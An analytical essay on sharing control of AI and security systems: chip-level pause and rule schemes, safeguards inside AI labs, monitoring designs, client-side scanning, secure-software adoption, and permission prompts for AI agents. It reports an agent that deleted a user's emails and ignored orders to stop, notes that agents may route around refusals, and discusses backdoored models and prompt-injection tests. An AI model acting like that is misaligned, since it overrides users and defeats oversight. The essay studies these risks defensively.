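In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin proposes a 3-of-3 scheme for pausing AI, in which three major international bodies must all approve its continued operation. Manufacturers would put a small security chip in industrial AI hardware, which would keep running only if it received signatures from all three bodies every week. At least one of them would have no military ties. If an AI seemed close to causing a catastrophe, any one body could withhold its signature, and most of the world's AI computing would stop within about a week. Buterin wants to be able to cut worldwide AI computing by 90–99% for a year or two.

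The signed message wouldn't name any device. It might read "AI chips may run in week 41", so a signature that kept one company's chips running would work for every other company's. To stop the three bodies from secretly signing for a favoured customer, the chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain. Laws tend to exempt armies, and Buterin thinks this all-or-nothing design would make that hard. He also prefers it to export controls, which are based on trusting only one's own side.

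Requiring all three signatures makes it very easy to stop the chips. With the earlier 10% figures, the chance that all three bodies wrongly keep the chips running is 0.1%, but the chance that at least one wrongly stops them is 27%. The chips could also stop by accident. The scheme needs 156 signatures a year, and if each had a one in a thousand chance of failing to arrive, the chance of an accidental shutdown would be 14% a year. Letting the chips run for a few extra weeks after a missed signature would mostly solve this, but it would also delay a real pause by the same few weeks.

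Buterin leaves laptops and phones out of the scheme, and expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage anyone from extending it to them. AI chips that companies have already bought lack the security chip, and a government with its own factories could order new ones without it. He suggests random inspections. So far the scheme is only a few paragraphs in an essay that doesn't name the three bodies or specify the hardware.

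### Rules enforced inside the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious version, developed for ARIA, a British research funding agency. Each AI chip would be sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would handle everything going in or out. The guarantee processor could sign statements about what the AI chip had done and refuse work that broke a rule.

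Suppose two rival states agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model unless both consent, and a company in one of them starts a training run on 50,000 chips. Each guarantee processor counts its own chip's operations, and the processors add up their counts over encrypted links. They can then prove to the other state that the total is below the limit, without revealing the exact total or anything about the model. If the states also want enforcement, the chips can stop at the limit until they receive signatures from both states.

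Trying to open the enclosure would trigger a circuit that wiped the chip's secret keys and perhaps also blew enough microscopic fuses to destroy the chip. This circuit would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

Petrie and colleagues leave open whether the chip's owner, a group of states or someone else would set the rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) concentrates on states. In its basic design, the chips accept new rules only if every member of a small group of approvers, probably major powers or blocs, has signed them. Each approver can therefore veto any rule, including those aimed at its own companies, but the rules can be only as strict as the most risk-tolerant approver will accept.

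A vote could replace the veto. With ten votes (*n*) and a threshold of seven (*k*), a state would need four votes to block a rule alone. (Aarne and Petrie's formula, *n* − *k*, gives three, which is one too few.) The other states could outvote a state with fewer votes and slow down the type of chip it relies on, so Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on a veto.

The rules on a chip have to expire, because otherwise a state could avoid a new rule by never installing it. A chip would therefore lock itself after, say, three months without an update. But if every approver can veto updates, any of them could demand concessions by threatening to let everyone's chips lock. Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the old rules during a dispute. But the same majority could publicly sign stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. The chips could use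 remote attestation to show which rules they were running, though a state could claim that some of its chips had gone missing in transit.

They also describe a worse possibility, in which a state bypasses the restrictions on its own chips and then uses its veto to keep them in place for everyone else. That state alone would be free to build what it liked, which is the kind of concentration the system was meant to prevent. Partly for this reason, they think an agreement to verify compliance, with no automatic enforcement, would probably be more stable. If one side cheated, the other could respond at once, without first having to bypass the restrictions on its own chips.

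Aarne and Petrie's simple model suggests that either kind of agreement could last if each side valued winning the AI race at about 1.5 times the present balance of power, cheating first gave at most a 75% chance of winning, and an uncontrolled race carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe. In a rough check that scores the present balance as 100, victory as 150, and defeat or catastrophe as 0, cheating scores 0.9 × 0.75 × 150, or about 101, very slightly more than keeping the agreement. If catastrophe scores −100 instead, cheating scores only about 91. The conclusion therefore depends on both governments regarding catastrophe as much worse than defeat, which seems reasonable for a nuclear war, but some leaders may not think that way.

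### What exists and what is only a design

Some of the parts exist, such as Nvidia's graphics processors with confidential computing, although Petrie and colleagues noted in April 2025 that this feature didn't yet work across several processors. The TEE.fail attack has since defeated Nvidia's checks, and a guarantee processor would have to withstand a government that owns the building and has years to attack it. The enclosure and the rule-setting system were still proposals in 2025. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security.

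Rival states would also have to trust the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart a random one in every thousand finished devices. This would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 doctored devices. But one doctored device might be enough to steal a powerful model, and the inspection would miss it 999 times out of 1,000.

They also suggest splitting trust in the hardware. Each bloc would make its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two processors' outputs disagreed. A back door in one would be useless unless the other had the same back door. They guess this might raise the cost of the security from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. The blocs would still have to agree on an enclosure to protect the circuit that compares the outputs.

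### Shared authority inside AI projects

Even if a company's chips are under international control, its chief executive may still be able to use the model however they like. Forethought is particularly worried about versions without guardrails (the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests), because someone planning to seize power could ask such a version for help. It proposes that companies require several people's permission to use these versions, or avoid making them. The restrictions would have to apply to senior executives, who are best placed to demand an exception.

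Forethought proposes dividing the work of training to make it harder to plant a secret loyalty in a model. One team would write the description of how the model should behave, while others wrote the code that turns it into training data, produced the data, and trained the model. Several people would review all the code. After training, the company would take a fingerprint of the model's parameters and store copies in several safe places, so that others could later check that nobody had altered the model. Banks divide duties in much the same way to prevent a repeat of what happened at Barings, where Nick Leeson oversaw both trading and settlement and could therefore hide his losses.

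Two reviewers could still conspire, as Forethought acknowledges. Any retraining might also remove the guardrails, but researchers retrain models routinely, so a company can't treat every such change as an emergency. A larger problem is that the reviewers may not be independent. The project director in Forethought's scenario, who replaces his staff with AI systems, could keep a rule that five reviewers must approve each change and fill all five posts with copies of one model. The five would then amount to a single key holder under his control. Forethought wants human teams to keep control of the separate stages even after AI can do all the work, and wants armies to buy AI systems from more than one developer.

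Bodies outside the company could hold some of the authority. Contracts could give a government and its AI supplier each a veto over especially dangerous projects. States could share control, as the United States, Britain and Canada did through a joint committee on nuclear weapons under the wartime Quebec Agreement. Forethought suggests that large groups of autonomous weapons should act only on orders that several officials have approved. Bigger changes of strategy would need more approvals, and the courts might also have a veto.

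An outside auditor with a veto also needs enough access to know when to use it. Forethought cites an experiment in which Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams of auditors to find it. Auditors with the training data succeeded, but a team that could only query the model failed.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but argues that a government can't rewrite a supplier's contract by itself and that people who would lose influence have a reason to resist. It also expects many would-be dictators to be opportunists who would never try unless the means were already available. These arguments are plausible, and the measures take few resources compared with redesigning the world's chips. But they are rules that an organisation imposes on its own leaders, and Forethought offers no example of an AI company that has upheld them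 against a determined chief executive.

### Three kinds of monitoring

Any limit on dangerous work requires some way to find out who is breaking it. Peterson and colleagues discuss this for biological weapons, which a few people could make in a small laboratory that no satellite would notice. They estimate that reliable detection would take about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state carries out, and compare three ways to organise it:

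| Kind | Who sees the data | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Top-down | The authorities | Tends to lead to abuse |
| Mutual | Everyone, including the public watching the authorities | Destroys privacy |
| Automatic | Software, unless the data meets criteria agreed in advance | Very hard to build |

The idea of mutual monitoring comes from David Brin's book *The Transparent Society*. Under this arrangement, officials who spy on their neighbours know that the neighbours can watch them do it. This limits abuse, but it also means that nobody can keep secrets.

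Peterson and colleagues prefer automatic monitoring, which relies on confinement and raises an alarm only when agreed criteria are met. For example, a program might compare orders for laboratory supplies and flag a customer only if they had bought every ingredient for a known pathogen. The alarm could encrypt the customer's name, with the key split between a judge, a health regulator and a privacy commissioner. No human would learn the name until two of the three agreed that the alarm was genuine.

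One historical example is ThinThread, a system started by William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, which intercepts communications. ThinThread filtered data and automatically encrypted what it held on individuals. Analysts could decrypt a person's data only if a judge found probable cause to connect that person with a serious crime. The programme ended shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a similar system without the filtering and encryption eventually replaced it.

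ThinThread suggests that engineers can build at least a simple version of such monitoring. It also shows that the protections can matter little when one organisation owns the system, because that organisation could remove them and keep the surveillance. The judge controlled the decryption of each record but had no control over the system's design.

Peterson and colleagues go further in their proposed defence against nanotechnology weapons, in which the monitors also watch one another. If one malfunctioned or cheated, the others would physically intervene. Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that the complete system would hold "an effective monopoly of force". Such a monopoly is odd in an argument for decentralisation, and it makes the system's safety depend on the monitors being truly independent.

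### Why rare crimes produce mostly false alarms

A tripwire that is right 99.9% of the time can still be wrong nearly every time it goes off. Suppose that a messaging service scans 100 million pictures a day and that 100 of them show child abuse. The scanner recognises 90% of the illegal pictures and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones:

```
illegal pictures flagged:    100 × 90%           =       90
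innocent pictures flagged:   99,999,900 × 0.1%   ≈  100,000
share of alarms that are right:   90 ÷ 100,090   ≈    0.09%
```

Fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be genuine. If checking each alarm took a minute, the service would need over 200 people working eight-hour days, and they would spend almost all that time looking at innocent people's private pictures. For half the alarms to be genuine, the scanner could flag only about one innocent picture in a million.

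The same scanner's alarms are far more reliable when it is used on a small group of suspects. If investigators scan 10,000 of the suspects' pictures and 1,000 are illegal, it will flag 900 illegal pictures and 9 innocent ones, so 99% of the alarms will be right. This is a practical reason, apart from privacy, to require grounds for suspicion before a search.

Software that only looks for copies of known pictures probably errs less than 0.1% of the time, but software that has to decide whether an adult is grooming a child may err more often. The Brussels Times' *End of 'Chat Control'?* reports that experts found no technology able to detect abuse images without "unacceptably high" error rates. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection organisation, disagrees about known images, saying that matching them is effective and protects privacy.

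### Scanning on the user's device

Client-side scanning bypasses end-to-end encryption by checking messages on the sender's or recipient's device. Its supporters see it as automatic monitoring with an agreed trigger, because the device reports only content that matches a list.

The list usually contains perceptual hashes, which are fingerprints that stay nearly the same when somebody resizes or slightly edits a picture, unlike the ones that reveal any change to a program. To find pictures that aren't on the list, a phone would have to run an AI model trained on similar material.

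*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) argues that client-side scanning is automated bulk interception spread over everyone's devices. The list of material to scan for must stay secret, so users can't check what is on it. A government could add pictures of a protest, and a software update could extend the scan from pictures to text. An outsider might also get a protest photograph flagged without the list-keeper's knowledge, by altering an illegal picture until its fingerprint matched the photograph's and then submitting the altered picture to the list.

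Attackers could also send a journalist an innocent-looking picture that triggers a report. Scanners on servers have this weakness too, but attackers can study a scanner on every phone as much as they like. Criminals can switch to an app without a scanner. Putting the scanner in the operating system would make it harder to avoid, but it could then read everything on the phone, and a bug in it might let others do so too.

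In 2009 China required a program called Green Dam on every new PC. The authorities presented it as a filter for pornography, but it also searched for and reported political phrases such as "Falun Gong". It was so badly written that any website a user visited could take over the computer.

Apple's 2021 design was much more careful and divided control in two ways. A fingerprint could go on the list only if at least two child-protection organisations in different countries supplied it, and Apple's servers couldn't decrypt any flagged picture until an account had about thirty matches. Users could also avoid the scan by not backing up their photographs to Apple's cloud. Abelson and colleagues praise Apple for publishing the design, which allowed researchers to find attacks on its fingerprints, and for then delaying the launch. They conclude that if some of the best people in the field couldn't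 make such a system safe and useful, it probably can't be done. Apple later abandoned the design.

That conclusion is too strong to draw from one failed design, but the objection about the list doesn't depend on Apple's mistakes. Requiring two organisations in different countries to list a picture makes it harder for one government to add it, but doesn't help if both governments want it there or if Apple ships an update that ignores the rule.

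The European Union has argued about such scanning since 2022, when the European Commission proposed letting authorities order companies to scan private messages, including encrypted ones. Mondaq's *Chat Control* reports that the European Parliament excluded encrypted services from these orders in 2023, and that Denmark, which then chaired the talks between member states, proposed dropping the orders in October 2025. A temporary law allowing voluntary scanning by companies lapsed in April 2026, and a new one replaced it in July.

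The new law runs until 3 April 2028 and doesn't apply to end-to-end encrypted messages. According to bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*, it also protects messages before a device encrypts them, which rules out the client-side scanning that the old law allowed. A company reviewer has to check each suspected case before the company reports it, so reviewers will still see false alarms, but most shouldn't reach the police.

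Negotiators have not settled the permanent law. In the main dispute, member states want companies to be free to scan all users, while the Parliament wants compulsory scanning of suspects only (Meister, 2026, *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*). A sixth round of talks ended in September without agreement on private chats (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). By 1 December, the two sides had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out (*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*, 2026). At least nine governments still wanted voluntary scanning of unencrypted messages to cover new images and grooming, where errors are most likely. The next round was due on 8 December.

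### Whether a shared switch is a control point

Buterin's scheme would split control among three organisations, but it would also create an off-switch for machines that don't have one today. At present, nobody can easily disable a chip that a hospital has already bought. If the hospital ran its model on industrial chips under the scheme, any one of the three organisations could stop the model within a week, and so could a thief who destroyed one organisation's key.

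To address this objection, Aarne and Petrie would put the mechanism only in specialised AI chips, never in personal devices, and would have governments commit in law to using it only against threats to international security. If the chips were used only for verification, their owner would know exactly what each proof revealed and could refuse to provide it. They also hope to include a baseline that no later rule could remove. It would let small groups of chips run anything and let larger groups keep running models that the authorities had once approved. This would keep the hospital's model working through any dispute between states, but they expect the baseline to be very difficult to build into early versions.

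Their broadest reply is that governments won't adopt anything like this unless they believe AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and governments that believe this will impose controls anyway. Shared, privacy-preserving controls would then be better than the alternative. I find no flaw in this comparison between two kinds of control, but it is a weaker reason to install the mechanism in advance.

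Abelson and colleagues warn that once scanning capabilities are built, "reasons will be found to make use of them". Similarly, once a chip accepts rules from governments, adding another rule is easy.

A veto also protects only the parties that hold one. If three powers must all sign, each is safe from the other two, but an agreement among all three could still harm a fourth country or their own citizens. For example, even governments that disagree about almost everything else might agree to deny dissidents access to powerful AI.

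The danger of the switch depends largely on whether its holders can choose a target. Buterin's signatures can't single out a newspaper, and a body that used them to make a threat would also be threatening its own country's companies. Aarne and Petrie also discuss operating licences for individual devices, which would let a government shut down that newspaper's machines and leave everyone else's running. To prevent this, they propose reversing the threshold, so that a licence from any one of several major states is enough and a device stops only if all of them refuse. This would let a newspaper cut off by its own government get a licence from a rival state, but it would also let a criminal gang do the same.

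## Adoption, cost and required expertise

Some kinds of protection have reached a billion people, most of whom did nothing to get them. However, past adoption gives good reason to doubt that architectures that work in laboratories and on military helicopters will spread beyond computer enthusiasts, or even to them. Programmers have known about capabilities since 1966, for example, yet most desktop programs still run with all of their user's authority.

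### Why insecure systems stay in place

Peterson and colleagues blame the installed base, the software and equipment that people already have. They estimate that what now rests on insecure foundations is worth several trillion dollars. A hospital moving to a capability-based operating system would need new versions of its records and payroll programs and its scanner drivers. Suppliers have little reason to write these versions for a system that hardly any hospital uses.

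Peterson and colleagues explain why new companies usually don't start with secure foundations, even though they have no old software to replace. Attackers mostly go after large targets, and a young company is much more likely to fail because nobody wants its product than because of an attack. It only needs to be a less attractive target than other companies. New employees also know the usual methods and would need training in unusual ones.

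Suppose a start-up has a 1% chance each year of a break-in that would cost it $500,000. Its expected loss is $5,000 a year, which wouldn't pay for a month of a security engineer's time. Ten years later, it has a 30% annual chance of a break-in that would cost $20 million, an expected loss of $6 million a year. It can now afford secure foundations, but it has a million lines of code on the old ones and may find monitoring and insurance cheaper than starting again. Peterson and colleagues claim that all large corporations manage their insecurity this way instead of fixing it. The calculation also leaves out customers' losses, a gap that Buterin's proposal for legal liability is meant to close.

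Peterson and colleagues predict that after a disaster, managers would spend more on familiar techniques that don't work, because they recognise them as best practice and won't try something experimental in an emergency. A hospital director who bought what every other hospital bought can defend that decision even if it fails. The prediction is plausible, but the paper supports it only with a general remark about how weakly the world has reacted to past attacks. Governments do sometimes pay for unfamiliar methods, as the American military did with seL4 and Britain has with CHERI, though neither was responding to a disaster at the time.

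The paper's most urgent recommendation is to add capability-based security to the American electric grid's software. The paper cites an estimate by the insurer Lloyd's that a cyberattack on the grid could cause up to $1 trillion in damage.

### Growing a new system inside the old one

Peterson and colleagues propose a remedy called genetic takeover. The term comes from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who suggested that the first living things stored their genes in mineral crystals, and that DNA developed alongside the crystals before replacing them. In computing, the new system runs inside the old one and cooperates with it. As more people adopt the new system, they can move their work over gradually until the old one is obsolete. Cities deal with earthquakes in a similar way. They require owners to strengthen unsafe buildings when renovating them, rather than demolishing every unsafe building.

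Boeing's engineers did this on a small scale when they ran the helicopter's whole Linux system on top of seL4 and then moved its important parts out of Linux one at a time. Peterson and colleagues cite personal computers as a precedent for taking over a whole industry, since they at first did jobs that mainframes didn't do and later displaced them. That precedent is too encouraging, because personal computers gave buyers something new, while a capability system mostly does what the old system did and its main benefit is preventing attacks.

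In 2017 the paper listed several projects that were trying to grow in this way, including Capsicum, Sandstorm and Secure EcmaScript. None had been widely adopted by then, and they have had mixed success since.

Capsicum lets a program on a Unix-like system give up its ambient authority. The program opens the files it needs and then enters a mode in which it can't open anything else by name. Users don't notice any difference, but programmers have to adapt each program. FreeBSD, a free operating system found mostly on servers, has included Capsicum since 2012 and uses it in some of its own tools, but Linux, which is far more common, has never included it.

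Sandstorm was meant to make installing a web application on one's own server as easy as installing an app on a phone, and it kept each document in a separate sandbox. The start-up behind it failed to build a business, and in 2017 its team joined Cloudflare, a large internet company, while volunteers continued to maintain the software. Sandstorm's founder then built Cloudflare's service for running customers' code, which gives that code access to resources through capabilities. The technique therefore reached many more programs, but on Cloudflare's machines rather than the users' own servers that Sandstorm was designed for.

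Secure EcmaScript restricts JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, so that a piece of code can use only the references it receives. It has had the most success in cryptocurrency. MetaMask, a popular cryptocurrency wallet, uses a successor to isolate the many pieces of third-party code it contains, so that a malicious piece can't easily steal the user's keys. This fits Duettmann's suggestion that secure software could mature in cryptocurrency, because thieves attack it so persistently that insecure programs don't last. In the view of Peterson and colleagues, software elsewhere doesn't yet face enough attacks for bad foundations to fail early.

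### When people manage their own keys

Even a secure system that everybody could install might not help people who don't understand it. The best-known evidence concerns PGP, an email encryption program first released in 1991. The sender encrypts a message with the recipient's public key, and only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. Each user therefore has to create a pair of keys, publish one, keep the other secret, and find the right public key for everyone they write to.

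In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Whitten and Tygar asked twelve experienced email users, none of whom could explain public-key cryptography, to play the coordinator of a political campaign. Each had to send the candidate's secret itinerary to five colleagues in a signed and encrypted email. They had 90 minutes, the manuals, and occasional emails from the "colleagues" pointing out what had gone wrong.

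Only four of the twelve participants succeeded. Seven encrypted the itinerary with their own public key, so their colleagues could not decrypt it. One created new keys for each colleague. Three sent the itinerary unencrypted, and one of them apparently believed that the program had encrypted it automatically.

Whitten and Tygar had chosen PGP 5.0 because its interface was good by ordinary standards, so they didn't think clearer buttons alone would help. People sit down to send an email, not to manage their security, so they put off learning about it. They also can't learn safely by trial and error, because nobody can make a leaked secret private again.

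*Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt* (Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) repeated the exercise with Mailvelope, a browser extension that adds PGP to ordinary webmail. Ten pairs of students were asked to exchange tax details. Only one pair succeeded. It took them 45 minutes, and they were the only pair in which someone had already learned about public-key cryptography. The most common mistake was the same as in 1999. One student sent a friend his private key and its password. Another said, "After five minutes, I would have just given up and called."

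The groups were so small that the fall from a third to a tenth could easily be chance. The second test was also harder, because both people in each pair were beginners. But the participants were young and at university, so the general public would probably have done no better.

Automation helped more than new interfaces did. Simson Garfinkel and Robert Miller repeated the 1999 experiment with 43 beginners (Kafura 2009, *Usability Studies*). Their prototype created and managed keys by itself, and they concluded that this was a workable way to protect email. However, Ruoti and colleagues describe a 2006 study in which PGP hid so much of the process that people weren't sure whether a message had been encrypted.

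Several architectures still rely on people to manage their own keys. On Bluesky, Ana the nurse can leave a hostile server only if she holds her own key. These experiments suggest that most people in her position would let the server keep the keys.

### Permission prompts

Approving an AI agent's actions requires no cryptography, but it does require attention, which is also limited. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming agent approve 97% of the requests they see. Anthropic paid for a study in which 1,053 professional testers worked on code with the agent. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more requests.

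The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing to lose, so people guarding their own files might do better. But real users don't seem much more careful, since a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the prompts switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports it analyses. In 80 of them, the agent's actions went through without any prompt, often because the user was tired of answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever is inside that file. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that such approvals don't necessarily show trust, since a programmer who keeps clicking "allow" may be tired or late with a delivery. Refusing may not prevent an action, because the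 agent can look for another way to do it.

Users could set rules in advance instead of answering an agent's every request. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people without a software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what its user had asked for. One group approved each action, a second relied on an AI model's review, and a third wrote a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

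The rules gave the weakest protection. Yan's figures imply these approximate results:

| Who decided | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|
| The user, one action at a time | 60% |
| An AI model | 54% |
| The user's own rules | 40% |

People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent was about to act. They approved most of its requests. Users had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but writing them used up much of the time saved.

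This is a problem for CaMeL and similar designs, which need somebody to write a good policy. Technical skill doesn't always help. Yan mentions an AI safety researcher whose agent deleted messages from her real inbox and ignored her orders to stop, even though she had told it to confirm before acting. Her instruction was only text for the model to interpret, and nothing outside the model enforced it.

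A sandbox would have enforced it, but sandboxes take work to maintain. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls Anthropic's own sandbox safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability the agent needs. Buterin can do this configuration himself, but he still tells readers not to assume that his local set-up is secure.

### Servers that people don't want to run

Moxie Marlinspike, the cryptographer who founded Signal, made a widely quoted case against designs that depend on individuals' own machines. In *My first impressions of web3* (2022), he argues that people "do not want to run their own servers", and that even enthusiasts and software companies no longer want to. On the early web, everyone was expected to publish from their own computer. Companies that offered to do it for them succeeded, then extended their lead by adding features quickly. A shared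 protocol changes slowly because many independent parties have to agree. After more than thirty years, most email was still not encrypted end to end, while WhatsApp went from no encryption to full end-to-end encryption in about a year.

"Web3" was the name for a new generation of blockchain services that were supposed to reverse this. Marlinspike built two small applications to try it. He found that a phone or browser can't realistically take part in a blockchain, so it has to get the ledger's contents from a server. Almost all applications got this data from one of two companies, Infura or Alchemy, and used it without checking it, although it wasn't signed.

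He also made an NFT, a blockchain entry that is supposed to represent ownership of a digital item. The entry pointed to a picture on his own web server, which showed different images to different viewers. OpenSea, the main NFT marketplace, removed the NFT after a few days. It then vanished from his wallet too, because the wallet got its list of what he owned from OpenSea. The entry was still on the blockchain, where no one could delete it, but this made no practical difference.

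The wallet was of the same kind as MetaMask, which he describes as depending on three such companies. So the constant attacks that Duettmann hopes will produce secure software pushed wallets to protect their users' keys, but not to stop depending on a few suppliers. Thieves exploit poorly protected keys at once, but nobody had yet exploited that dependence.

Marlinspike's critics mostly dispute the word "never". Staltz accepts that supposedly decentralised projects involve a surprising amount of centralisation, but objects that, as his title puts it, *Some people want to run their own servers*. *Unpacking Moxie's "People don't want to run their own servers"* agrees that home servers are very hard to sell to people without technical skills, but notes that some people already have them. A commenter in *Web3*, a forum discussion among developers of decentralised software, argues more usefully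 that people will gladly run a server but don't want to administer it and keep it up to date.

Millions of people own a home internet router and never think about it, which supports the commenter's point. But if the owner doesn't have to administer a home server, a company still controls its updates, even though the data is no longer stored in a company's building.

Marlinspike concludes that designers should accept that a few organisations will run most servers, and should use cryptography to reduce how much people have to trust those organisations. He also wants software to become easier to write, because programs that need large teams tend to serve the interests of the people who build them.

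### Protection that people never notice

WhatsApp took this approach to bring encryption to about a billion people through an update that hardly changed how the app looked, as Abu-Salma, Danilova and colleagues note in *Obstacles to the Adoption of Secure Communication Tools*. The update used the protocol that Signal had developed. The phone creates the keys, and a central server passes the public ones to the owner's contacts, so the user does none of the work that Whitten and Tygar's participants failed at.

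The same researchers interviewed 60 people in Britain and found that they used the apps their friends used. Difficulty of use was not the main reason they avoided secure apps. Each new secure messenger split the potential users further. Many interviewees also thought encryption was futile against a capable attacker. They did not need to be persuaded to use WhatsApp, because they and their friends already used it.

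Web certificates spread in a similar way. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular website, and a browser needs one to set up an encrypted connection safely. Site owners used to apply for certificates, usually pay for them, and renew them by hand. Let's Encrypt, a free service that a non-profit organisation opened in 2015, replaced this with an exchange between programs:

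```
web server:     requests a certificate for clinic.example
Let's Encrypt:  sends back a random text
web server:     puts the text at an agreed address on clinic.example
Let's Encrypt:  fetches the text from there and signs the certificate
```

Normally, only someone who controls the site can put the text there. The server repeats the exchange before each certificate expires, and visitors don't have to do anything.

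In both cases, a small number of engineers did the difficult part once, inside products people already had. Both also depend on central organisations. A certificate authority such as Let's Encrypt could issue a certificate to an impostor, and the few companies that make browsers decide which authorities to trust. WhatsApp could remove its encryption with another update, as Meta later did with the option to encrypt Instagram messages.

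The server that hands out keys is a less obvious weakness. When Ana first writes to Ben, her phone asks the server for Ben's public key. A malicious server could send an attacker's key instead. The attacker could then read Ana's message, re-encrypt it with Ben's real key and pass it on. Signal lets users detect this by comparing keys in person or over the phone. Herzberg, Leibowitz and colleagues (2021) warn in *Secure Messaging Authentication Ceremonies Are Broken* that people who skip this step are exposed to a hacked or malicious server.

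In *When SIGNAL hits the Fan* (2016), Schröder, Huber and colleagues staged such an attack on 28 computer science students. They told the students to verify their contact's identity, but 21 failed to compare the keys, and 13 of those believed they had succeeded. Of the seven who did compare them, only three suspected an attack. The app showed two long keys without instructions for using them. Signal has since redesigned that screen, but the change helps only people who open it.

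Phones can do some of this checking themselves. If the server has to publish every key in a log that it can't secretly alter, Ben's phone can check the log for keys listed under his name that he never created. WhatsApp and Apple have introduced such logs. The logs follow Marlinspike's advice closely, since one company still runs the servers but outsiders can catch it if it cheats.

### AI in place of expertise

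If people are bad at judging an agent's requests, another AI model may be able to do it. Anthropic ran an automated check on its testers' 1,053 dangerous commands, and the check blocked 89% of them, including 800 that a person had approved. People blocked only six that the check had let through. In an independent evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against its latest models with the check switched on.

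Those attacks had been designed against an older model, so they don't show how well the check would stop an attacker who had studied it. In another test, an improved version still missed 7% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research had built to find its weak points. Anthropic also reports on sessions flagged by its safety system. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

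In Yan's experiment, the AI reviewer did no better than people who approved each action. This is compatible with Anthropic's result because the actions were different. Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous, whatever the user was working on. Yan's agent took actions, such as sending a message, that might have been fine in another context but were wrong because the user hadn't asked for them. An AI model may know far more than a user about dangerous commands without knowing what that user would have wanted.

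AI could also explain the choice and let the user decide. Yan built a program that uses a language model to translate a tool's technical description into plain terms for what the tool does, such as "spend" or "delete". It correctly identified the main action for 90 of 100 unfamiliar tools, and every action for 69. But the tools' makers supply the descriptions, so a dishonest maker could try to disguise what a tool does.

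The strongest objection is that this moves trust from the user to the assistant's maker. Anthropic makes the agent and the check and sets the default, so it decides what counts as dangerous for everyone who keeps the default, and it can change that definition in an update. In October 2026 it announced it was extending the default to most of its Claude apps. It also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and reports that business customers who use the check complete about 25% more code changes. Administrators can add their own prohibitions or turn the check off, and Anthropic still advises people to review risky changes to important systems themselves.

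A hospital could reduce this dependence by having a second company's model, or an open-weight model on its own machine, review what the agent does. But someone would have to set that up and know whether it worked. AI-written proofs avoid the problem, but no proof checker can confirm that an action is what the user would have wanted.

Users could perhaps keep making the decisions they pay attention to. They reject only 3% of Claude's individual requests but 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work. Some of those rejections surely have nothing to do with safety, but a design that asked users to approve the plan and then enforced it, as CaMeL enforces its plans, would require their attention where they seem willing to give it.

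### Who gets protected

These architectures could increase the imbalance of power they are meant to reduce if only the skilled and the wealthy can use them. A ministry or an AI company can pay for verified software, sealed servers and staff who know how to use them. Its own files would become harder for outsiders to inspect, while it could still read the files of people who can't afford the same protection.

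Low adoption also weakens protection for the skilled minority who do use these tools. Marlinspike points out that running his own mail server does little for his privacy because his correspondents use Gmail. Using a rare tool can also attract attention. Abu-Salma and colleagues cite a study of an activist organisation whose members thought encryption was justified for secrets but "paranoid" for everyday messages. If only people with secrets encrypt, the authorities can learn whom to watch without reading any messages, whereas using encryption reveals almost nothing about a person once a billion people do it by default.

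Experts can still protect other people if a design lets them check something that everyone shares. Suppose that 1% of a messaging service's users compare keys correctly and report any mismatch. If the service secretly replaced the keys of 500 users chosen at random, the chance that at least one would notice is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. That should deter mass surveillance. It gives much less protection to a journalist who is the only target, because nobody will notice unless she or the person she is writing to checks the keys.
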